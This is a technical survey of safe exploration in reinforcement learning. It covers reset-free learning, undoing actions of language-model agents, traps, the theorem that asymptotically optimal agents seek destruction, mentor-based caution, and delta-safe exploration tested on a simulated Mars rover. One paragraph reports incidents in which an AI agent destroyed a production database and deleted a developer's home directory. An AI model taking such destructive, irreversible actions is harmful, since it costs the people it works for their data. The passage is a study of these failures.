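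The main limitation, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Leave No Trace therefore reduces the number of irreversible mistakes but still depends on someone to undo the first ones. It also counts all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

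### Learning with few or no resets

Standard methods usually perform worse without resets. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that removing resets made them fail on challenging tasks. Sharma and colleagues increased the time between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps for a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, and performance fell sharply for both. Changing how the algorithm estimates long-run value fixed the problem for the cheetah, which can practice running anywhere, but did not help the fish, which has to get away from its target before it can practice swimming to it again.

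They also compared methods designed for this setting, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives final performance on three simulated tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | moving a mug | closing a door | inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| forward and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L (seeks out unfamiliar states between attempts) | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
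| VaPRL (chooses which states to practice from) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| standard learning, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the peg task, only frequent resets worked. Without them, the peg tended to get stuck around the goal box. On the mug task, the three methods designed for rare resets did better than standard learning with frequent resets, and two of them were also more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, performance fell by 37 percent for the policy trained with frequent resets, but by only 2 percent for VaPRL and 14 percent for forward and reset policies.

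Newer results are better, at least where the robot cannot get stuck. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested a common algorithm on five additional tasks with sparse rewards, and the algorithm learned all five without resets. One modified version did about as well as training with resets on all but two of them. But the experimenters restricted the simulated cheetah's movements so that it could not make the irreversible mistake of flipping over.

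A common approach on real robots is to choose tasks that undo each other. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, cite earlier work in which a robot hand trained this way for over 60 hours without human resets. Their own robot arm alternates between putting a cube into a tray and taking it out. They compared a rule that calls for help only when the cube is out of reach with one that also calls after two failures in a row. In 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded on 79 percent of attempts under the first rule and 66 percent under the second, which also needed twice as much help per success. This is weak evidence against the second rule, because there were only five sessions. Calling for help after repeated failures makes sense when they are a sign that the robot is stuck. Here they mostly were not, since an attempt right after a failure was about as likely to succeed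 as any other, and this may explain why the extra calls did not help.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) gives the agent a rollback operation that undoes bad steps. In two benchmark environments, the method reduced catastrophic failures by over 99 percent and raised total reward by 55 to 66 percent compared with standard Q-learning. Most of the benefit came from the rollback. A simulator can provide such an operation, but a robot that has broken a glass cannot undo the break, and the paper leaves real-world equivalents to future work.

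### Undoing the actions of language-model agents

Restoring saved copies of files can undo some of a software agent's actions, but it may not undo all of them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers agents in which a language model uses tools such as databases and web browsers. It divides the agent's state into its context, which is the information the model has accumulated, and the state of the outside world. One can always roll back the context by deleting the latest part, but how far one can roll back the world depends on what the agent did to it.

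Several systems now combine the two. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note on what went wrong. This makes the agent like an episodic learner, which goes back to the start but keeps what it has learned.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first condition, but it doesn't help with the third if an outsider has already read an email.

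They sorted 536 tools for such agents into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for effects such as sending content to outsiders. About 62 percent of the tools were R0, and 115 of the other 203 were R4. These labels are drafts, and a reviewer who rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of the labels. The share of R4 tools does not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

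Their experiments show that restoring a state can destroy value. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. Similarly, deleting a table the agent had added to a database made the database look as it had before, but also deleted a row someone had since added. With the cream in the coffee, by contrast, the earlier state is gone but nothing of value is lost. Merging the changes kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

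Agents have also made such mistakes outside experiments. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. An attempt to undo a mistake can also be irreversible. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model, while trying to undo an error, mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted everything in it.

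## Traps and the limits of exploration

If nobody resets an agent and its environment is not recoverable, the agent may fall into a trap and permanently lose some of the reward it could have earned. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) compares the highest values the agent can attain after each action in a state, in the limit as the discount factor γ tends to 1. Values are scaled so that a constant reward of r has value r. An action enters a trap if its value in this limit is below that of the best action in the same state.

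Suppose the rover can wait at base or drive out, and the crater has no exit. In the limit, waiting is worth 0.1 and driving out is worth 0.0875, because one trip in eight ends in the crater. By this test, driving out therefore enters a trap, even though most trips end safely. The rover has only one action on the plain, so it cannot make another mistake there.

Baumann and colleagues call a state escapable if the agent can leave it and reach the recurrent class where the best policy earns its reward. If the agent can be certain of getting there, the state is not a trap.

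### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy uses two small worlds to show that no learner can be sure of avoiding traps. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, a and b. In the first world, a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, while b moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second world, the effects of a and b are swapped.

Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so the probability p that it takes action a first is the same in both. The table shows the most reward it can earn over T steps.

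| First action | probability | first world | second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p | T | 0 |
| b | 1 − p | 0 | T |
| expected reward, at most | | pT | (1 − p)T |

The best policy for each world earns T, so the regret is at least (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one world the agent loses at least half the attainable reward, and its regret grows in proportion to T. The agent learns which world it is in after a single step, but in the bad case that step has already taken it into the trap. If only one of k actions is safe, the same argument with k worlds gives a loss of at least 1 − 1/k of the attainable reward in at least one world, or 90 percent for ten actions.

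Prior knowledge reduces the expected regret. An agent that knows the first world has probability 0.99 should choose a, and its expected regret is then 0.01T, which is much smaller but still grows in proportion to T.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. As the paper describes the dilemma, the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it because it might lead to disaster.

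The dilemma remains even when the agent knows a safe action. Suppose the agent can always earn 1/2 per step safely, and it also has an untried action that leads either to a reward of 1 per step forever (Heaven) or to 0 forever (Hell). Over T steps, let τ be the number of safe steps the agent takes before trying the other action, with τ = T if it never does. Its regret is τ/2 if the action leads to Heaven and (T − τ)/2 if it leads to Hell, and these add up to T/2 for any τ. The agent learns nothing about the untried action from the safe steps, so τ has the same distribution in both cases. The two expected regrets therefore also add up to T/2, and at least one of them is T/4 or more.

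### What random exploration does

Many learners explore with the ε-greedy rule, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.1 repeatedly visits a state with four actions, one of which is fatal. Even if its preferred action is safe, each visit is fatal with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. The learner survives 100 visits with probability 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 percent. Knowing in advance which action is fatal would not help, because the rule would still include that action in its random choices.

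The designer can lower the exploration rate over time. The table gives the probability that the learner is still working after a given number of visits, for a constant rate and for rates that fall as 1/t and 1/t², where t is the visit number.

| Exploration rate | 100 visits | 10,000 visits | 1,000,000 visits | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1/t | 26% | 8% | 2.6% | 0 |
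| 1/t² | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a learner with rate 1/t explores infinitely often and is certain to take the fatal action eventually. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64. A learner with rate 1/t² therefore explores one or two times on average and then stops, which is why most such learners survive. But the random choice treats all four actions alike. If one of the other actions is the best and the learner does not already prefer it, the probability that it never tries that action is also 64 percent. (Both figures are exactly 2/π.)

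Kosoy remarks that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Optimal in every computable environment

More careful exploration might seem to be the answer. To see how far it can go, one needs a definition of successful learning that applies when the environment is not a finite decision process. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two. As before, V\*(h) is the highest value any policy can attain after history h, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy. For a given class of environments, a policy is

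- strongly asymptotically optimal if V\*(h) − V^π(h) tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class
- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first t steps tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions that give a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. Under a strongly optimal policy, the probability of choosing the better action tends to 1. Weak optimality only requires the share of steps with the better action to tend to 1, so a weakly optimal policy can keep deliberately choosing the worse action at ever longer intervals.

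The class of environments considered here contains every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. These probabilities may depend on the whole history, and the environment may never return to an earlier state.

Under both definitions, as under asymptotic optimality in mean, the agent's past losses are ignored. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that deliberately entered a "hell" it could not leave would therefore count as optimal. They consider this problem apparently unavoidable when learning in environments with traps, including finite decision processes.

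They also prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal, even in the class of deterministic computable environments. Suppose that "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, with γ = 0.9. A run of three downs reduces the value at the start of the run from 0.5 to at most 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, so a strongly optimal deterministic policy can make only finitely many such runs. Now suppose a second environment is identical until the last of these runs ends, but from then on three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The policy never makes another such run, so it earns at most 1/2 per step, while always going down would be worth 0.73.

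A random policy can avoid this problem by starting such runs infinitely often while the probability of starting one at any given step tends to 0. But simple random exploration is not enough. If a discovery is possible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an ε-greedy learner that explores with probability 1/t at step t has about a 29 percent chance of never exploring at any of those steps.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, that considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length. The probability that Inq takes the next step of an expedition depends on how much it expects the whole expedition to change its beliefs. Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration probability tends to 0. If its planning horizon stays bounded, its value approaches the optimum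 in every computable environment.

### The theorem that curiosity kills

In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues prove what this standard implies for an agent in a dangerous environment. Their main theorem has two premises:

- The agent's policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.
- The true environment is computable and satisfies the "No Heaven" assumption: with probability 1, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum.

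The paper concludes that, for any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in the paper's terms, "incapacitated".

No Heaven only rules out near-maximum reward for most of the period the agent cares about, so the agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. A rover that earns 1 on nine steps in ten, at random, and 0 on the rest satisfies the assumption. Any environment whose rewards never exceed 0.99 also satisfies it, provided the agent still considers a reward of 1 possible.

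An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. More precisely, there must be a computable plan, a number of steps k, a probability ε above zero and a type of situation that a program can recognize. The situation must occur infinitely often, and each time it does, following the plan for k steps must cause the event with probability greater than ε. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

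The central step of the proof is the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognizable type of situation occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will respond to it infinitely often by following any given computable plan for any given number of steps.

To see why, suppose the rover keeps coming to the rim of a canyon, and the plan is to drive straight on for one step. Assume it follows this plan only finitely many times, say twice. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the rover drives on a third time, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable because the true environment, the plan and the rule for recognizing the rim are all computable. The rover never drives on a third time, so it sees the same things in both environments.

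In the imagined environment, the rover is one step from Heaven every time it stands at the rim, so the best attainable value there is 1. The No Heaven assumption keeps the rover's own value below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes and the rover's policy is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the first premise, so the rover cannot stop after two tries or any other finite number. The proof extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the rover carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step short of completing the plan, and the same argument applies.

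The theorem follows because, if destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent repeatedly follows a plan that can destroy it. Each attempt destroys the agent with probability greater than ε, so the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. With ε = 0.01, this chance is below 1 percent after 500 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents. It requires the dangerous situation to make up a positive share of all steps in the long run, so an agent that meets the danger more and more rarely may escape. The theorem covers Thompson sampling, which is weakly optimal, and Inq, which is strongly optimal. For both agents, the lemma holds even without the No Heaven assumption.

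### How demanding the standard is

One could object that no sensible designer would require optimality in every computable environment, since the agent would also have to do well in environments where driving into a canyon for the thousandth time brings perfect reward forever. Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and present the theorem as a reason not to want asymptotic optimality. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't try it, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

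They consider the result substantial because even asymptotic optimality, which they regard as a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, leads to destruction.

They chose such a general class because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a small, fully observed decision process. They argue that if the theorem held only for finite decision processes, one could still hope that the problem would disappear in practice as AI improves, as crashes of self-driving cars might.

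A more practical limitation is that the theorem does not bound when the destruction happens. Asymptotic optimality does not constrain any finite initial period, so an agent could follow a safe policy for its first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem therefore does not give the probability that a machine with a fixed working life is destroyed within that life. Finding that probability requires a calculation like the one for ε-greedy exploration, which depends on how the particular agent explores.

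### What "incapacitated" covers

The word "incapacitated" suggests that an agent that can no longer destroy itself must have been harmed. Cohen and colleagues defend this usage in a footnote. They concede that one would not call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot has so many ways to destroy itself that losing all of them would mean a huge loss of ability. They note that, as staff at mental hospitals know, a person can do so even with a pen.

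This argument covers typical cases, but the formal definition is broader. If an engineer builds a fence around the only canyon in the rover's world, falling in becomes inaccessible, but the rover has lost nothing of value. The definition also requires a fixed probability ε. If an agent becomes sturdier over time, so that the most dangerous plan available destroys it with a probability that shrinks toward zero, destruction becomes "inaccessible" even though it is possible at every step. Both agents satisfy the theorem without being destroyed or disabled.

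The proof doesn't assume that E is bad, so the theorem applies equally to good events. If the rover keeps getting chances to photograph a rare cloud, it will eventually do so. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. They suggest it could mean that all future rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or that a particular human judge would probably say, after a given history, that the agent had been destroyed. Any of these definitions works because the theorem holds for every event.

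### Agents with narrower beliefs

The lemma depends on the imagined environment where one more try leads to Heaven. If the agent's class of possible environments excludes that environment, the proof fails. Cohen and colleagues state that their results concern agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and they note in the 2019 paper that one could easily give Inq a smaller class. A rover that knows for certain that canyons are fatal can be asymptotically optimal in its class without ever driving into one.

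However, a smaller class of environments does not always help. The class could contain only the Heaven and Hell environments from the example with a safe action that pays 1/2. To be strongly optimal in Heaven, the agent must eventually try the unknown action with probability 1. Until it does, its history is the same in both environments, so it is also certain to try the action in Hell. After that, it counts as optimal in Hell because its actions no longer make any difference. The problem depends on whether the class contains two environments that the agent can tell apart only by taking the risk.

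Cohen and colleagues also used agents with much narrower beliefs in their experiment. They placed Inq, Thompson sampling and a third asymptotically optimal agent, BayesExp, in a 10-by-10 grid. The agents knew that each cell was empty or contained a wall, a reward dispenser or a trap, but not which. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start, so even a direct route to one passed through at least four other cells. Four cells chosen at random are all free of traps with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

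In 20 simulations, the asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, received more reward. The experiment illustrates the danger but does not test the theorem, because all the agents planned only six steps ahead and approximated the ideal policies.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can also give up asymptotic optimality and maximize expected value under its own beliefs. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this with a prior over all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

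Cohen and colleagues explain why an agent might rationally stop exploring. In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, action 1 pays immediately with probability 1/4. If it does, the agent continues with it and earns 1 forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step and then earns 1/2 forever. The value of trying once is

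1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is higher than the 0.5 from never trying. The agent should therefore explore early in its life.

Suppose instead that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if action 1 would pay at once in all the remaining cases, one more try would be worth at most

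102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. Waiting does not change this bound, because action 0 provides no new information, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a single failure at step 9 or later is already enough to stop it.

If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 500, this agent will still receive 1/2 forever. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, but given its beliefs, it was right to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable, given the consequences of asymptotic optimality.

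An agent that stops exploring is not necessarily safe. In a variant of the example, the agent has one untried action, which either gives a reward of 1 forever or destroys the agent. If the alternative is a safe reward of 1/2, trying the action is worthwhile whenever the agent gives the good outcome a probability above 1/2. With a prior of 0.6 on the good outcome, the agent would accept a 40 percent risk of destruction at its first step. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the general point in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them.

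### The verdict on ergodicity and later work

Cohen and colleagues, who use "ergodic" loosely to mean "communicating", conclude that their theorem helps to justify the ergodicity assumption, because a learner's prospects without it are so poor. They also recognize that the assumption has led to useful designs for some settings. But they conclude that the theorem also casts doubt on how far results that rely on the assumption apply to the real world. They compare it with the assumption that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. When that is slightly wrong, an algorithm often performs only slightly worse. But an algorithm designed on the assumption that every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophes.

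They suggest that people could make the assumption approximately true for a while, as parents do for children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may cause a broken arm but not a fatal injury, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

Plaut and colleagues take the criticism of asymptotic optimality further by grouping it with approaches that assume every error is recoverable, because it counts an agent in Hell as a success. They also include the guarantee for Mentee in this group, because it compares the agent with its mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. As alternatives, they list giving the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe or letting it ask for help.

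Ebtekar and Cohen agree that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments. They change the agent's prior to allow a large negative reward, −L, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, something new can improve the agent's situation only slightly but could, as far as the agent knows, lead to a reward of −L forever.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below. Since no reward exceeds 1, this must happen once the agent assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to receiving −L forever, or 2 percent for L = 99. The Try Everything lemma relies on an imagined Heaven that the agent cannot rule out, and this design adds an imagined Hell that outweighs it. The drawback is that the agent does not distinguish between good and bad novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the same caution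 may keep the agent from achieving outcomes that require better performance than any mentor can achieve.

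## Safe exploration as the ability to return home

A designer who cannot assume that the agent will always be able to return home can require it to preserve that ability. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that people do this when they learn. A skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift, and a novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it is shut off. Moldovan and Abbeel apply the same constraint to exploration by allowing the agent to use only policies that will probably leave it able to return home.

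### The definition of a δ-safe policy

The agent starts at a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T an operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and the agent switches to a return policy π_r. Let S_T be its state at that moment. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities P, but it has a belief β over possible worlds. Let h_P(s, π) be the probability that policy π, starting from state s in world P, ever reaches home. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

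E_{P∼β} [ E_{S_T} [ h_P(S_T, π_r) ] ] ≥ δ

The parts of the formula, from the inside out, are:

- h_P(S_T, π_r), the probability of getting home from one particular state in one particular world
- the inner expectation, which averages over the states where the outbound policy may have taken the agent by the time of the recall
- the outer expectation, which averages over the possible worlds
- δ, the safety level that the designer chooses.

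The choice of π_r comes before both averages, so the agent needs one return policy for all the states and worlds. The agent must be able to return home with probability at least δ, but it does not have to do so.

For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the operator recalls the agent with the same probability, 1 − γ, at every step. The probability of recall at step t is then (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the agent is recalled after 9 steps on average when γ = 0.9 and after 99 when γ = 0.99.

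This example uses the rover that can wait at base or drive out, with a crater that has no exit, and assumes for now that the rover knows all the probabilities. It gets home with probability 1 from base, 0.875 from the plain and 0 from the crater. If it always drives out, its policy is safe at level 0.64 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.14 for γ = 0.99, because with a higher γ the recall tends to come later, when the rover is more likely to be in the crater. A safety level therefore means little without knowing how long the mission is likely to last.

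If the agent is certain that its world is communicating, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, so the constraint has no effect. In other worlds, Moldovan and Abbeel do not require the agent to be certain of returning, because there is nearly always some very unlikely sequence of events that would break the system.

### Why simpler definitions fail

A list of permitted states and actions cannot always separate safe policies from unsafe ones. Suppose the rover drives out once and, if it gets back, waits at base from then on. This policy is safe at level 0.875 or higher, however late the recall comes. The policy of always driving out uses the same action at base and crosses the same plain, so any list that permits the first policy also permits this one, even though its safety level tends to 0 as the recall gets later.

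Moldovan and Abbeel make this point with a small process that contains a sink, a state with no exit. One policy takes a single risky action that leads to the sink with probability 0.2 and, if the agent avoids the sink, moves back and forth safely forever, so it is safe at level 0.8. Another policy starts with the same action and passes through the same state, but there it repeats an action that leads to the sink with probability 0.1 each time. Taken once, this action is less risky than the first policy's risky action, but after seven repetitions the agent is more likely than not to be in the sink, and eventually it is certain to be there. Safety therefore depends on how often the agent takes a risk, which only a policy determines.

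The formula puts the choice of π_r outside the average over worlds because the agent must choose a return policy without knowing which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example to the weaker requirement that a way home exist in each possible world. The agent can move from its home to a state B, from which two roads lead on. In one world only the upper road goes home, in the other only the lower one does, and the agent gives each world probability 1/2. Any return policy from B succeeds with probability 1/2, but the weaker requirement gives the trip to B a safety level of 1 because a way home exists in both worlds.

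The formula can be too strict when the agent will learn something on the way. If a signpost at B showed the right road, the trip would be safe in practice, but a return policy that depends only on the agent's location could not use the sign. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm reduces this problem by replanning after every observation, but this helps only after the agent has seen the sign.

Averaging the possible worlds before checking whether the agent can get home can also make a policy look safe when it is unsafe under the agent's belief. Suppose the rover thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the crater has no exit and a 50 percent chance that it can climb out with probability 0.05 per step. In the average world, it climbs out with probability 0.025 per step, so it is certain to get out eventually. Under its actual belief, the probability of ever getting out is only 1/2. The results differ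 because averaging makes the attempts independent, when in fact they all depend on whether the crater has an exit. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example with the same effect.

### Why exact safety is hard to check

Finding the best way home is a standard planning problem when the agent knows the transition probabilities, but it becomes NP-hard when the agent is uncertain about the world. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list can be satisfied together. Tsitsiklis also used 3SAT for the unichain condition.

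The construction can be pictured as a way home that crosses one river for each clause, with three fords at each river. Each ford stands for one part of the clause, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the agent can cross there only if that part holds. The same variable can appear at many rivers, so an agent that relies on x being true at one river cannot rely on x being false at another. The agent considers all assignments of true and false to the variables equally likely. The outbound policy takes the agent to the far side of the rivers and keeps it there.

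A return policy picks one ford at each river. It can succeed if and only if a single assignment opens all the chosen fords, and such an assignment satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the outbound policy is safe at some level above zero would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

The proof shows that it is hard to check whether a given outbound policy is δ-safe, which is the check a constrained explorer needs. The theorem concerns a slightly different question, whether any δ-safe policy exists, and in the construction one always does because the agent can stay at home. The safety levels in the proof are tiny, since with m variables a single assignment has probability 2⁻ᵐ. But the problem is no easier at δ = 0.98. One can add a world in which every ford is open and give it a probability just below 0.98, so that the answer again depends on whether the clauses can be satisfied.

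### A stricter constraint that is easy to check

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. They begin by writing safety as a reward. The probability of getting home is the expected total reward in a process that pays 1 on the first arrival at home and then ends. Because the recall comes at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the safety level in a world P is the expected value of

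Σₜ γᵗ (1 − γ) h_P(Sₜ, π_r)

Both are ordinary expected rewards, but they still have to be averaged over all the worlds in the belief. By Theorem 2 of the paper, one can work with the average world instead by subtracting a suitable penalty.

To derive it, fix a policy and let V_P(s) be its expected total reward from s in world P. This value is the reward of the next step plus the sum of P(s′ | s, a)V_P(s′) over all next states s′. Let p be the average of P under the belief. Averaging one term of the sum over the worlds, and leaving out the arguments s and a, gives

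E[P(s′)V_P(s′)] = p(s′)E[V_P(s′)] + E[(P(s′) − p(s′))V_P(s′)]

The first term on the right is what the average world would give. The second is the covariance between how likely the agent is to move to s′ and how good s′ is. It is negative when the agent is more likely to move to s′ in worlds where s′ is bad. The crater is an example, since the rover is most likely to stay there in the world where the crater has no exit. Adding these covariances to the average world's rewards makes its values equal the average values over the worlds.

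The exact covariances depend on the policy's value in every possible world. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel tried to find them by solving the problem, inserting the resulting values and solving it again. This worked on some simple problems, but in general the results can keep oscillating among arbitrarily bad policies. A cruder estimate avoids the difficulty. Because the values here are probabilities, V_P(s′) lies between 0 and 1, so the product (P(s′) − p(s′))V_P(s′) can never be lower than P(s′) − p(s′) or 0, whichever is smaller. This gives the correction term

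σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

which is zero for transitions the agent knows and negative for the others. Theorem 2 states that for every policy, the expected total reward in the average world, with σ added at each step, is at most the true average over the worlds. Any policy that reaches δ by this lower figure is therefore δ-safe.

For the crater with the doubtful exit, the probability of climbing out is 0 or 0.05, each with probability 1/2, so the average is 0.025. In the world without an exit, the probability of moving to base is 0.025 below its average. In the other world, the probability of staying in the crater is 0.025 below its average. Weighting each shortfall by 1/2 gives σ = −0.0125 − 0.0125 = −0.025. In the average world, the rover stays in the crater for an expected 40 steps, so its total penalty is 40 × 0.025 = 1. It then receives a reward of 1 for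 getting home, so the lower bound on its probability of return is 0. The true probability is 1/2, and the average world without the correction misleadingly gives 1.

### First the return policy, then exploration

The return policy enters the constraint only through the values of h, so the agent can plan in two steps:

1. In the average world, it finds the return policy that maximizes the expected total of 1 for reaching home plus σ for every step before that. The result, v\*(s), is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s. One policy is best from all states at once, so this step does not depend on where the agent will explore.
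2. It finds the outbound policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards and exploration bonuses, subject to the constraint that the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ[(1 − γ)v\*(Sₜ) + γσ(Sₜ, Aₜ)] is at least δ in the average world.

An exploration bonus is an artificial reward for actions whose effects the agent does not know well. Many existing exploration methods use such bonuses, and adding the constraint can make any of them safe. The planning problem in the second step is a linear program over occupation measures, like the one for limits on long-run costs.

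With the doubtful exit and γ = 0.9, the return values v\* are 1 at base, 0.875 on the plain and 0 in the crater. For a rover that always drives out, the left side of the constraint is 0.61, although the policy's true safety level is 0.82. At δ = 0.7, the method would therefore exclude a policy that is safe enough.

The best policy under a constraint often chooses at random between actions. Moldovan and Abbeel found that this can produce aimless walks, so their agent takes whichever of the proposed actions is safest. But suppose the crater is known to have no exit and the rover maximizes its usual rewards with δ = γ = 0.9. The best allowed policy drives out with probability 0.11 at each step at base and otherwise waits. Waiting is safer, so the agent would wait forever.

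After each action the agent updates its belief, makes its current state the new home and repeats both steps. It stops when no bonus is left to collect. The workshop paper suggests that the agent give up exploring and maximize only safety if no policy satisfies the constraint.

### Grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids whose squares have heights from 1 to 5, all equally likely in advance. The agent can move down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. They compared the method with an adapted version of R-MAX, a standard algorithm that rewards visits to poorly known parts of the environment. This version uses the same bonuses as their method but has no safety constraint.

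In the paper's examples, the unconstrained explorer jumps into a pit and gets stuck before it has seen the whole map. The safe explorer sees all of it. At one point it avoids a move because it has not found a way back, explores elsewhere until it finds one, and then makes the move. On randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the safety constraint also increased the share of the map that the agent explored.

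In one of the grids, the correction raises the estimated risk of getting stuck to 40 percent, twice the true risk. Moving east is safe with probability 0.8, because the return path crosses an unseen square that has a one in five chance of being too high. In the average world, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can retry until it succeeds, so it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. The correction for a move that is either possible or impossible is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt, or −0.4 in total. The bound on the probability of return is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the agent moves east only if δ is 0.6 or lower.

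### Mars

The larger experiment simulates a rover like NASA's Mars Science Laboratory on a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 kilometers by 1 kilometer. Radio signals between Earth and Mars are delayed by 16.6 minutes, long enough for the rover to drive about 20 meters, so it has to make some decisions alone. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the terrain into 5,000 20-meter squares. The rover can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping, which makes many descents irreversible. Its prior belief about the heights comes from orbital images, and it measures nearby heights more accurately as it drives.

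Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps, with γ = 0.999. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of its remaining uncertainty, and how long it took to plan each step.

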